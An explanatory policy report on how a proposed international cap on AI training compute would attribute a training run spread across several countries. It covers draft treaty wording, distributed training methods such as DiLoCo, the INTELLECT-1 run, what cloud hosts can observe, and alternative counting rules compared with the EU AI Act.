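# Attributing a multi-country AI training run to states under an international compute limit

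## What a compute limit counts and why a run in several countries is a problem

An international compute limit is a treaty rule that would cap the amount of arithmetic a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. No such limit is in force, but several groups of researchers have proposed one, mostly out of concern that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control. Governments would enforce the cap by tracking the specialised chips used for training. However, a developer can spread a single training run over data centres in several states, so a treaty needs a way to decide whose limit the run counts against and which governments are responsible if it exceeds the cap.

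### Counting a training run

A current AI model consists largely of parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs examples through the model, works out how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this a very large number of times. This work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The Nvidia H100, which much of the literature uses as a reference chip, is rated at 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

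Total FLOP is speed multiplied by time, regardless of where the chips are. Many chips working briefly can therefore do the same training as a few working for a long time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and that 16 would need two years, assuming 8-bit numbers and chips that reach half their rated speed.

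Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why it proposes capping the arithmetic used in training instead. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until after training, and by then a dangerous model could already exist. A developer can estimate the FLOP before the run starts, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. Total FLOP also tracks the cost of training closely and the model's capability roughly.

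MIRI concedes that compute is only a rough measure of capability, because better algorithms and better data yield a more capable model from the same arithmetic. It cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. MIRI also concedes that the rules for counting FLOP still contain technical ambiguities. There is also a legal ambiguity about where the FLOP took place.

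### The thresholds in the drafts

Scher and colleagues wrote the fullest draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a Coalition Technical Body would receive reports and coordinate inspections. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A party must report a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and the run needs approval and may be monitored. Below 10²² FLOP, a developer may train without telling anyone. Reaching that threshold would take 16 H100s about a week, so a hobbyist is unlikely to do it by accident.

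A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training, meaning further training of a model after its initial training. Any training of a model older than the treaty also counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could forbid large modifications.

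What counts toward the limit depends largely on two definitions, neither of which mentions territory. A "training run" is "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which includes initial training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The FLOP count is the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number of operations, so a developer cannot halve it by switching to 8-bit numbers.

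The 10²⁴ FLOP cap is low enough that two openly released models of 2025 exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4×10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B roughly 5×10²⁴. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap costs about a million dollars. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists more permissive proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would ban runs above 10²⁷ and require licences from 10²⁵ upwards. The paper compares the proposals on whether inspectors could detect violations, and expressly leaves aside questions of law and sovereignty.

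### Where the talks stand

Governments are a long way from adopting any of these numbers. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House version refers to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which makes the agreement sound closer to the MIRI draft than it is. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text is otherwise nearly the same.

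By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). On 20 November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The announced results do not include a cap on training.

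Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and they sketched six stages towards and beyond it. The second stage includes secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, the third includes negotiations on training caps, and the fourth includes a binding agreement. The incident channel seems to belong to the second stage. Anyone asking how a compute limit would treat a cross-border run therefore has to work from draft language, most importantly Article IV of the MIRI draft.

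### What Article IV leaves open

Under Article IV, each party must not conduct a training run above the cap itself and must "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. The first duty covers government projects, and the second covers companies, universities and everyone else.

Both duties depend on the words "conduct" and "jurisdiction", which are not among the twenty definitions in Article II of the draft. The omission causes no problem when a company trains a model on chips in its own country. But suppose a company in one state rents chips from an operator in another. The company might be the only one conducting the run, since it wrote the code and gives the instructions, or the operator might be conducting it too, since its machines do the arithmetic. Jurisdiction is also unclear, because states ordinarily claim it over both their own companies and what happens on their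 territory, so both states could claim it here.

The rest of the article reads as if a run has one location. Before a run above 10²² FLOP starts, the party must hand over the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing while "physically present at the training facility", in the singular. If a run uses three facilities, it is unclear whether one visit is enough or each site needs its own approval. A party that discovers a run above the cap must also report and halt it, but a government can only switch off chips it has access to.

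One singular noun does not explain the whole problem, because the same gap appears in another version of the text. *Article IV*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same wording on conducting and permitting but no on-site inspectors. Instead, the treaty's agency reviews the report, and the run may go ahead if the agency has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days.

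Article II helps somewhat with hardware. The draft obliges parties to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility, and a cluster includes any chips that have more total capacity than 16 H100s and are "networked to perform workloads together". Chips in three countries could meet that description. But Article V requires each party to deal with the clusters within its own jurisdiction, and a cluster spread across three countries is not wholly within any of them.

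The omission is odd because Scher and colleagues saw the same problem in another part of their draft. Article VIII restricts research into more powerful training methods, and its fourth paragraph lists many ways in which parties must not assist banned research, including funding it, hosting it and providing chips for it. According to the commentary, the list is long because a company in one jurisdiction might hire an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third, and each state should still have to prevent its own piece of the activity. Article IV has no such list. A lawyer could argue that this difference is deliberate, and that parties have no duty about foreign-directed training beyond the words "conduct" and "permit". It seems more likely to be an oversight, since Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration and leave much of the detail to later annexes.

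Article VIII also restricts research on distributed training, in which one developer trains a model across several distant sites, where the methods would let developers avoid monitored facilities. This might slow the technique's development, but it would not remove the methods that already exist for training with little communication between sites.

### A run in three countries

The following example shows how much depends on the wording. A company in State A directs the training of a new model from scratch, using data centres in three states. The run uses 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP, twice the cap. The chips in State C came from State D, which licensed their export. All four states are parties to the agreement unless stated otherwise.

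| State | Role | FLOP on its territory | Compared with the 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Home state of the developer, and a host state | 0.8×10²⁴ | 80% |
| B | Host state | 0.7×10²⁴ | 70% |
| C | Host state | 0.5×10²⁴ | 50% |
| D | Exporting state for C's chips | none | 0% |
| Whole run | | 2.0×10²⁴ | 200% |

Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 400 H100s in A, 350 in B and 250 in C could finish this in a little over three weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outside observers can mostly detect a facility of 10,000 H100s, but that detection gets much harder below that size. These three sites are far smaller, so the states would depend heavily on what the operators declare.

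The example involves initial training because modifying an older model would be capped at 10²³ FLOP, and each of the three parts would exceed that cap on its own. Under the more permissive proposals, the whole run would be legal, but a larger run split the same way would raise the same difficulty.

Article IV can be read as making each state responsible for the whole run. The definition supports this reading, because a training run is a process that optimises a model's parameters, and the example has one model and one process, which used 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP. If an entity in B took part in conducting that process, then B permitted a run above the cap. The treaty's purpose also supports this reading, since a model is no safer for having been trained in three places. Article V's rules against evasion support it too, since they forbid parties from breaking up a chip cluster to get under the size limit,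 and it would be strange to forbid that but let them split a run.

The other reading is that each state is responsible only for its part of the run. Article IV refers to entities within a party's jurisdiction, and only 0.7×10²⁴ FLOP of the training took place within B's. This reading is attractive because it holds governments responsible only for what they can control and inspect. C supplied a quarter of the computation, and its officials may not know that A and B supplied the rest. Holding C responsible for the full 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP could mean finding it in breach because of computing it had no way to see.

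But if each state is responsible only for its part of the run, nobody in the example has broken the rule, and the cap becomes a cap per country. Three hosts could together provide 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and ten could provide 10²⁵. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says that only about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. A cap that rises with the number of host states would hardly limit training. The whole-run reading therefore seems to fit the text and its purpose better, but C's complaint still needs an answer.

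### Three separate questions

Much of the confusion comes from treating "whose run is it?" as a single question, when a treaty has to settle three.

One question is whose limit the run counts against. The MIRI draft caps each run and gives no state a yearly budget, so the question is which FLOP the technical body counts when it checks whether a particular state has kept to the cap. A treaty would settle this accounting question with a counting rule. A rule that assigned all the FLOP to the developer's home state would put A at 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP and B and C at zero. A rule that assigned them to the states where the computation took place would put all three below the cap.

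Another question is who is legally responsible if the run breaks the agreement. A state is not automatically responsible for what private companies do. Lawyers ask whether the company's conduct is attributable to the state, meaning that the law treats it as the state's own act. They ask separately whether the state failed in its duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The accounts do not settle these questions. Suppose the counting rule assigns the whole run to A, and B's government learns halfway through that its data centre is being used for a run above the cap. B might still be at fault for letting the job continue, even though none of the compute counts against it. D's position is different again, because it only licensed the chips and hosted nothing.

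The last question is who must report. Each part of the example run is 50 to 80 times the 10²² FLOP reporting threshold, so A, B and C would all have to file a declaration on either reading of Article IV. D would not, although Article V would have required it to give notice of the chip shipment. If each host declares only its part, the technical body receives three accurate reports of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5×10²⁴ FLOP, each below the cap. If each host declares the whole run, the body receives three reports of 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP, which it could mistakenly add up to 6.0×10²⁴. To get the right total, it has to know that the three reports concern the same run, and that depends on what each host can find out about the job on its chips.

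## Training runs that have used several data centres, and what each site can see

Whether State C could learn that A and B are working on the same model depends on how the developer divides the training and how much data the sites exchange.

### Training one model at several sites

Training runs that span several data centres usually use data parallelism, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes as training several copies of a model at once. Each site trains its own copy on a different part of the data, so the sites adjust their copies differently at every training step. They have to keep combining these adjustments, or they will end up with several poorly trained models instead of one good one.

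In conventional training, the copies of the model combine their adjustments after every step. This works well inside a data centre, where the links between machines are fast. Links between distant sites can be a thousand times slower, so the chips would be idle most of the time.

The solution is to exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which came out of Google DeepMind. One round works as follows:

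1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, often between 100 and 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is that site's update.
4. The sites average their updates and use the average to adjust the starting parameters.
5. Every site receives the result, and the next round begins.

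If θ is the set of parameters at the start of the round and θₘ is the copy at site m after its local steps, the average update over M sites is Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ). For example, if a parameter starts at 0.50 and three sites move it to 0.44, 0.47 and 0.41, the updates are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09, which average 0.06. Simple averaging would then set the parameter to 0.44 at all three sites. DiLoCo adds momentum, so a parameter that keeps moving in the same direction from round to round moves further. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that momentum produces a much better model than simple averaging.

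Under this procedure, no site trains a separate piece of the model that B or C could claim as its own. After the first exchange, every copy reflects the arithmetic done at every site, which fits the reading of Article IV under which there is one training run with one total.

Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 100. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times, which lowers the peak bandwidth the sites need. The chips can also continue training while a fragment is in transit. But the sites still have to synchronise, so a slow or broken site delays the rest.

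Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes that constraint. Each group of chips, or "learner", sends its updates to a central program called the syncer. The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners (one in most of the experiments), allows a short grace period for others, then combines the updates and sends out the result. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. A learner that drops out can catch up later, and the developer can add learners for a few hours when spare chips become available.

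Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this by simulating frequent chip failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop its broken parts. Models trained the two ways scored about the same on standard tests. The experiments used far fewer real chips than they simulated, and the largest model in the main comparisons had 9 billion parameters, so they do not prove that the method works equally well for the largest models.

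This resilience is inconvenient for a treaty. If State B discovers that its data centre is contributing to a run above the cap and switches off the chips, it has done what it can to halt the run, but under this design the learners in A and C continue.

### INTELLECT-1

The clearest public example of training across borders is INTELLECT-1, a language model that the startup Prime Intellect and its partners trained between 10 October and 22 November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Thirty independent providers supplied machines in five countries on three continents. The run started with four machines and peaked at 14, each with eight H100 chips, or 112 in total.

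The machines used DiLoCo over ordinary internet connections of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. Links inside a modern training cluster can reach 3,200. Each machine trained by itself for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged updates with the others. Distance made the exchange slower but left the training between exchanges unaffected:

| Location of the machines | Typical time per exchange | Share of time spent training |
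|---|---|---|
| United States only | 103 seconds | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 86% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83% |

So the run lost about 13 percentage points of chip time by being spread over three continents instead of one country. A company would need a reason to accept that loss, and avoiding a treaty limit might be enough.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to run the token through the model and four to work out how the parameters should change. INTELLECT-1 has about 10¹⁰ parameters and was trained on about 10¹² tokens, so the run took about 6×10²² FLOP. That is above the MIRI draft's reporting threshold but far below its cap.

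The technical report does not give chip-hours by provider or by country, although Jaghouar and colleagues include a map of the machines and thank the contributors, many of them only by online handle. If the five countries had contributed equally, each would have hosted about 1.2×10²² FLOP, just above the draft's reporting threshold of 10²². Any country with less than a sixth of the total would have been below it. A government that looked only at its own territory could therefore have concluded that there was nothing to report, even though the whole run was six times the threshold.

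The model performed respectably for its size and date. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above Meta's LLaMA-7B and well below LLaMA-13B, both of which were trained conventionally on the same number of tokens, 1 trillion. This comparison is weak evidence of how training across distant sites affects a model, because the models also differed in size and training data. Google's experiments are better evidence because they compared the two ways of training directly. They found almost no difference.

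### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, which has a central coordinator, from decentralised training, which has none and relies on computing power from a community of contributors. People often confuse the two, and the technical methods are largely the same, but it is much easier to say who is responsible for a distributed run.

INTELLECT-1 has been classed as decentralised because so many parties supplied the machines. For attribution, it looks more like a distributed run, because a treaty body that wanted to know who directed it would have had an obvious company to ask, Prime Intellect. The company's team added machines every few days, and when four out of twelve failed at once, the team decided to return to a saved copy of the model. Every machine also sent a signal to a master record every two seconds, and the system expelled any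 machine that sent none for six seconds.

Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, although several startups were trying to build one. Open networks such as those that trained Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B come closer to full decentralisation. The example run in States A, B and C is distributed rather than decentralised, because one company in A directs all of it.

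### Runs by the large developers

The largest developers also train across several data centres, but they publish much less about it. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 are the usual examples. *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, quotes Google's description of Gemini as "trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Google ran copies of the model on groups of 4,096 chips and kept the copies synchronised within and between data centres. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters.

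Those notes do not name a country for either run. Nor do Kryś and colleagues, who add that the distances between the data centres are not public. The companies' known infrastructure suggests that the sites could be fairly close together. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, described a group of Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha, three of them about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away. All of these sites are in the United States, though they span two states, Iowa and Nebraska.

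Google has disclosed one run over longer distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods over the same links. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. All the sites in Google's run were in one country, but the method does not require this.

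In November 2026 the AI company Core Automation trained a model of about 32 billion parameters at two sites roughly 9,000 miles apart, so the sites were almost certainly in different countries. The model has about three times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, but total training FLOP also depends on the number of training tokens.

The commercial reasons to spread training across data centres are getting stronger. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect them across regions. Microsoft already advertises a network that joins its AI data centres "around the world" into what it calls one giant supercomputer. Microsoft was describing what customers could do with the network, and did not say that anyone had used it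 to train a model in several countries.

### How large a cross-border run could be

Training across borders works, but INTELLECT-1, the best-documented example, was small by the standards of the leading companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, more than 8,000 times as much as INTELLECT-1. None of the accounts above describes a run of that size in more than one country. Before the runs of 2026, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as leading models.

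Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a hypothetical training run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. It describes such a run as feasible but predicts that developers will first build single data centres of several gigawatts. That prediction seems reasonable for companies that are free to build where they like.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that without restrictions, large runs would probably take place in a few large data centres, but a state that wanted to break an agreement might spread its run widely to hide it. They suggest that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small facilities, because several sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run.

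The size of the leading companies' runs is also the wrong comparison for a strict treaty. A run at the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 17 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and the example run in A, B and C about 33 times as much. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on volunteers' machines and never had more than 112 chips at once. A determined company with a thousand chips in three countries would have an easier job. Under the more permissive proposals, with bans starting at 10²⁷ FLOP, a violation would need about 17,000 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and there is much less public evidence that anyone could do that across borders.

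### What a host can see

A company that rents out chips already keeps detailed records, mainly for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help to regulate AI, describes these records. The company knows which chips the customer rented and for how many hours, and the customer can hardly falsify this. It also has the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, some of which the customer could fake. It measures power consumption and network traffic, and some companies also measure how hard each chip is working.

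An operator normally cannot see the customer's code, training data or settings. That is deliberate, since customers would not put valuable secrets on a machine whose owner could read them.

In the example, the operator in State B could therefore tell its government that a company from State A rented 350 H100s for a little over three weeks, and estimate the job at around 0.7×10²⁴ FLOP. It could probably also identify the job as AI training. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites software that recognised AI workloads with 95% accuracy from measurements of this kind, though in research conditions and without anyone trying to fool it. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that such software becomes less accurate when a developer divides the training among several providers. Power data alone is even weaker evidence, because a climate simulation can draw as much electricity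 as a training run.

All of this describes only B's part of the run. The best clue to the rest is the network traffic, because a site in a larger run has to send its updates elsewhere. Kryś and colleagues think that monitoring the volume of data and the addresses at the other end might reveal a run split across sites, but that this would be hard unless providers shared information.

INTELLECT-1 shows how faint a clue network traffic can be. Each update consisted of 10 billion one-byte numbers, or about 10 gigabytes. The machines passed updates around in a ring, so each machine sent roughly twice that amount per exchange. Averaged over the whole cycle of training and exchange, this is about 60 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage. The traffic also went through an encrypted private network, so an operator could have measured its volume but not read its contents. A developer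 who wanted to be less conspicuous could exchange updates even less often.

The layout of the network also affects what an operator can learn from the addresses. In a ring, B's machines exchange data directly with machines at other sites, so B's operator might see an address in State C. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the learners normally communicate only with the syncer, so B's operator would see a connection to the syncer but no sign of C's involvement, even if machines in C were doing a quarter of the work.

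### What the coordinator knows

The developer in State A can calculate the run total, which B and C cannot. In Decoupled DiLoCo, every learner reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update. The developer gets these counts from software it needs anyway to run the training. It also knows the number of parameters, so it can apply the same rule of six FLOP per parameter per token to each site and add up the results.

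The syncer does not have to be near the chips. It only combines updates, which takes little computation, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues run it on ordinary processors without any AI chips. A developer could put it in a state that has no covered chips and performs almost none of the run's FLOP. A chip register would not show that state as hosting any of the training, but the most complete record of the run would be on its territory. The state would arguably be taking part in the run too, since the syncer adjusts the shared parameters after each exchange.

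Some of that record exists at the other sites. Each learner's software keeps its own latest count of the steps the other workers have taken, which the system uses to keep its saved copies consistent. So evidence that B's chips belong to a larger run could be on machines in B, where the operator does not normally look. An inspector with access to the customer's software might find it within a few hours.

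Without that access, the government of B could require the operator to ask its customer whether the job is part of a larger run. An honest customer would give the total, but the government could not detect a lie from B's chip-hours and power readings, which would be the same either way. Ansari points out that nothing adds up the records across providers, and that they do not cover companies that own their machines. If one cloud company ran the data centres in both B and C, it could see from its records that the same customer had rented chips in both places for the same three weeks, but the two governments would know this only if the company told them.

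## Rules for deciding whose limit a run counts against

Even if the developer in State A honestly reports a run total of 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP, states still need a rule for deciding whose limit the run counts against. The rule must specify what links a run to a state, such as the location of the chips or the nationality of the developer, and how to divide the FLOP when several states have that link.

### Rules based on the chips

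The most obvious rule counts each FLOP in the state where the chip that performed it is located. To apply it, a host state must know which chips are on its territory and how much training they did. The location is the easy part, since seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. For the amount of training, a host could borrow a formula from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

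FLOP = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the average fraction of that speed the chips reach. For State B, their product is 350 chips × 2.0 million seconds × 2.0×10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.5, or 0.7×10²⁴ FLOP. B's operator knows N and L but may have to guess U and whether the customer used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which changes H by a factor of two. An operator that assumed 30% utilisation instead of 50% would report 0.42×10²⁴ FLOP.

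This rule puts the burden on host states, including those that have cheap electricity but no AI developers of their own. Its weakness is that the total compute allowed for a run rises with the number of states hosting it. A run of T FLOP under a per-state cap of K needs at least T/K host states, so two would have been enough for the example run.

Article V of the MIRI draft would slow the movement of chips by requiring a party to give 14 days' notice of a transfer and get the technical body's approval. But a developer can rent chips that are already in another country without moving any.

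Another rule would count the FLOP against the home state of the company that owns the chips. If a cloud company from B owned the data centres in both B and C, B's count would rise from 0.7 to 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the cap. The rule would mostly burden states with large cloud companies, and it would make them responsible for the decisions of customers whose code the companies cannot read.

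Ownership is also harder to establish than location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. The register in the MIRI draft would not fill this gap, because it lists the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections but not their owners. Even a complete list of owners would be easy to manipulate, because a company could sell its chips to a subsidiary abroad and lease them back without moving them.

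A rule based on exports would count C's 0.5×10²⁴ FLOP against D, which licensed the chips. It requires a record of each chip's origin and any resale. Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, the technical body would authorise and track every sale, so this record would exist for new chips but might not for chips sold before the treaty. Training would count against the few states that export advanced chips, though it happens years after the sale and on machines they do not control. Exporting is therefore a poor basis for counting FLOP, even if D has a duty to attach conditions to its licences.

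### Rules based on the developer

Counting the whole run against the developer's home state has the advantage of matching how companies make decisions. For example, Prime Intellect could have cancelled INTELLECT-1 even though others supplied the machines. The MIRI draft also gives this rule some support. Article I requires parties to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that a state's jurisdiction extends beyond its borders.

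To apply a home-state rule, governments must know who directs the run and where that company is registered or managed. For rented chips, the usual proposal is that cloud companies check their customers' identity, as banks do. Ansari describes checks that would cover the customer's key staff, stated purpose and ultimate owners. The United States introduced identity checks for foreign cloud customers in a 2023 executive order, which it revoked in January 2025. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such checks, so most of the eight would collect better information for a territorial rule than for a home-state rule.

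The burden would fall mainly on the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, according to Scher and colleagues. In their draft, the two states would initially run the Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties might reasonably worry about how strictly the council would interpret a rule that counts most large runs against its own members.

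The standard objection is that developers would use shell companies. Suppose the company in A sets up a subsidiary in State E, and the subsidiary signs the rental contracts and formally directs the training. The run would then count against E, but it would still be illegal because E's count of 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP is above the cap. The developer would gain a home state that might be less willing or less able to stop the run. A developer could also set up three subsidiaries, have each one direct a single site, and claim that there are three runs. The territorial rule has a worse problem, since it makes the run legal even if everyone tells the truth.

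A treaty could deal with simple shell companies by treating a corporate group as one developer. It could use the definition in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, which treats companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same person controls both. This would not cover a joint venture between independent companies from two states, which would need a separate rule. It also would not give the home state any power over chips abroad.

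A third rule would count the run against the state where the developer coordinates it. If this means where managers make decisions, it is a version of the home-state rule and fails in similar ways. If it means where the coordinating software runs, the rule is close to useless, because a developer can put the syncer of a Decoupled DiLoCo run almost anywhere, and a run like INTELLECT-1, whose machines exchanged updates in a ring, has no syncer. The syncer's records are a good reason to require its host state to preserve them, but they don't justify counting 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP against that state.

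### Where the developer releases the model

A release rule counts the run in the states where the developer offers the model, regardless of where training took place. Regulators can usually find out where a company sells its product. The burden falls on states with large markets, but those states also have the most leverage because they can threaten to exclude the developer.

A rule that counts a run against the state where its model is released applies too late for a treaty meant to prevent certain models from being built, because the model already exists by then. A developer could also finish the example run and use the model only inside the company, and there would then be no release to count. If it instead published the parameters online, people in every country could download copies that nobody could recall. The run would then count against every state or none, depending on how the treaty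 defined a release.

### Three ways of dividing the FLOP

Choosing a link does not settle how to count a run that has the same link to several states. Let Fₛ be the FLOP performed in state s, T the sum over all sites, and Qₛ the FLOP counted against state s. The main options are:

- Pro rata by site: Qₛ = Fₛ.
- All to one state, h: Qₕ = T, and Qₛ = 0 for every other state.
- In full against every state involved: Qₛ = T for each of them.

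The table applies these options to the example run, with compute in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The middle option uses the developer's home state as h, and the last treats both the home state and the host states as involved.

| State | Pro rata by site | All to the home state | In full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the counts | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
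| States above the cap of 1.0 | none | A | A, B and C |

h could also be the state that hosts the largest share of the run. In the example, that is again A, by a narrow margin. If the developer moved 0.1×10²⁴ FLOP of work from A to B, B would become the largest host and its count would jump from zero to 2.0. A developer could use this to choose which government had to deal with the run.

Counting a run in full against each of three states gives a total three times the computation performed. This looks like a mistake, but whether it matters depends on what the treaty limits.

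Under a cap on each run, counting the whole run against each state does no harm. The technical body checks whether Qₛ is greater than K, and when Qₛ equals T, this is true exactly when the run itself is over the cap. A run of 0.9×10²⁴ FLOP in the same three countries would be recorded as 0.9×10²⁴ for each of A, B and C. All three would be within the cap, and there would be no reason to add their figures together. Pro rata counting never flags a legal run either, but it misses illegal ones, including the one in the example.

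Counting a run in full against each state has a different effect under a national allowance. Suppose the treaty gave each state 3.0×10²⁴ FLOP a year for all its training runs together, or 9.0×10²⁴ for A, B and C combined. The example run, at 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP, would use 6.0×10²⁴ of this and leave each state only 1.0×10²⁴ for the rest of the year. If the company had done all of the training in A, the run would have used 2.0×10²⁴. In general, a run in n states would use n times as much allowance as the same run in one state, which penalises states for sharing data centres even when they are not hiding anything.

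With an allowance, the counts therefore have to add up to T. Pro rata counting meets this requirement, and its main weakness largely disappears because each extra site uses up some state's allowance. Counting the whole run against the home state also meets it, but a developer could then set up a subsidiary in any state with unused allowance, so the shell-company problem would be more serious than it is under a cap on each run.

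The MIRI draft sets no national allowances, so double counting is not a good argument against applying its cap to the whole run. A treaty with both a cap on runs and national allowances could apply the cap to a run's total compute and count each state's share against that state's allowance.

### How the EU and California count

Existing laws impose duties on companies, so they do not need to divide a run's FLOP between states. Lawmakers still had to decide whether to count training done abroad, and the European Union and California both count it.

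The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider can try to rebut this presumption. The Act does not ban training above the threshold, but the provider must take on extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. A provider should estimate the total before the main training run starts and, if the estimate is above the threshold, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission says that the Act covers companies inside and outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market.

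The location of the chips does not decide whether the EU AI Act applies. Suppose the example run were ten times larger, with 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5×10²⁵ FLOP at its three sites, all outside the EU. Each site would be below the EU threshold, but the developer would have to report 2.0×10²⁵ FLOP if it offered the model in Europe. If all three sites were instead in the EU and the developer never offered the model there, the Act would not apply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market.

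The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated this October. The amendments left this threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can still change it, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Enforcement has changed more. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer outside Europe could therefore lose access to the European market because of a training run, even if the Commission has no power to shut down the sites where it takes place.

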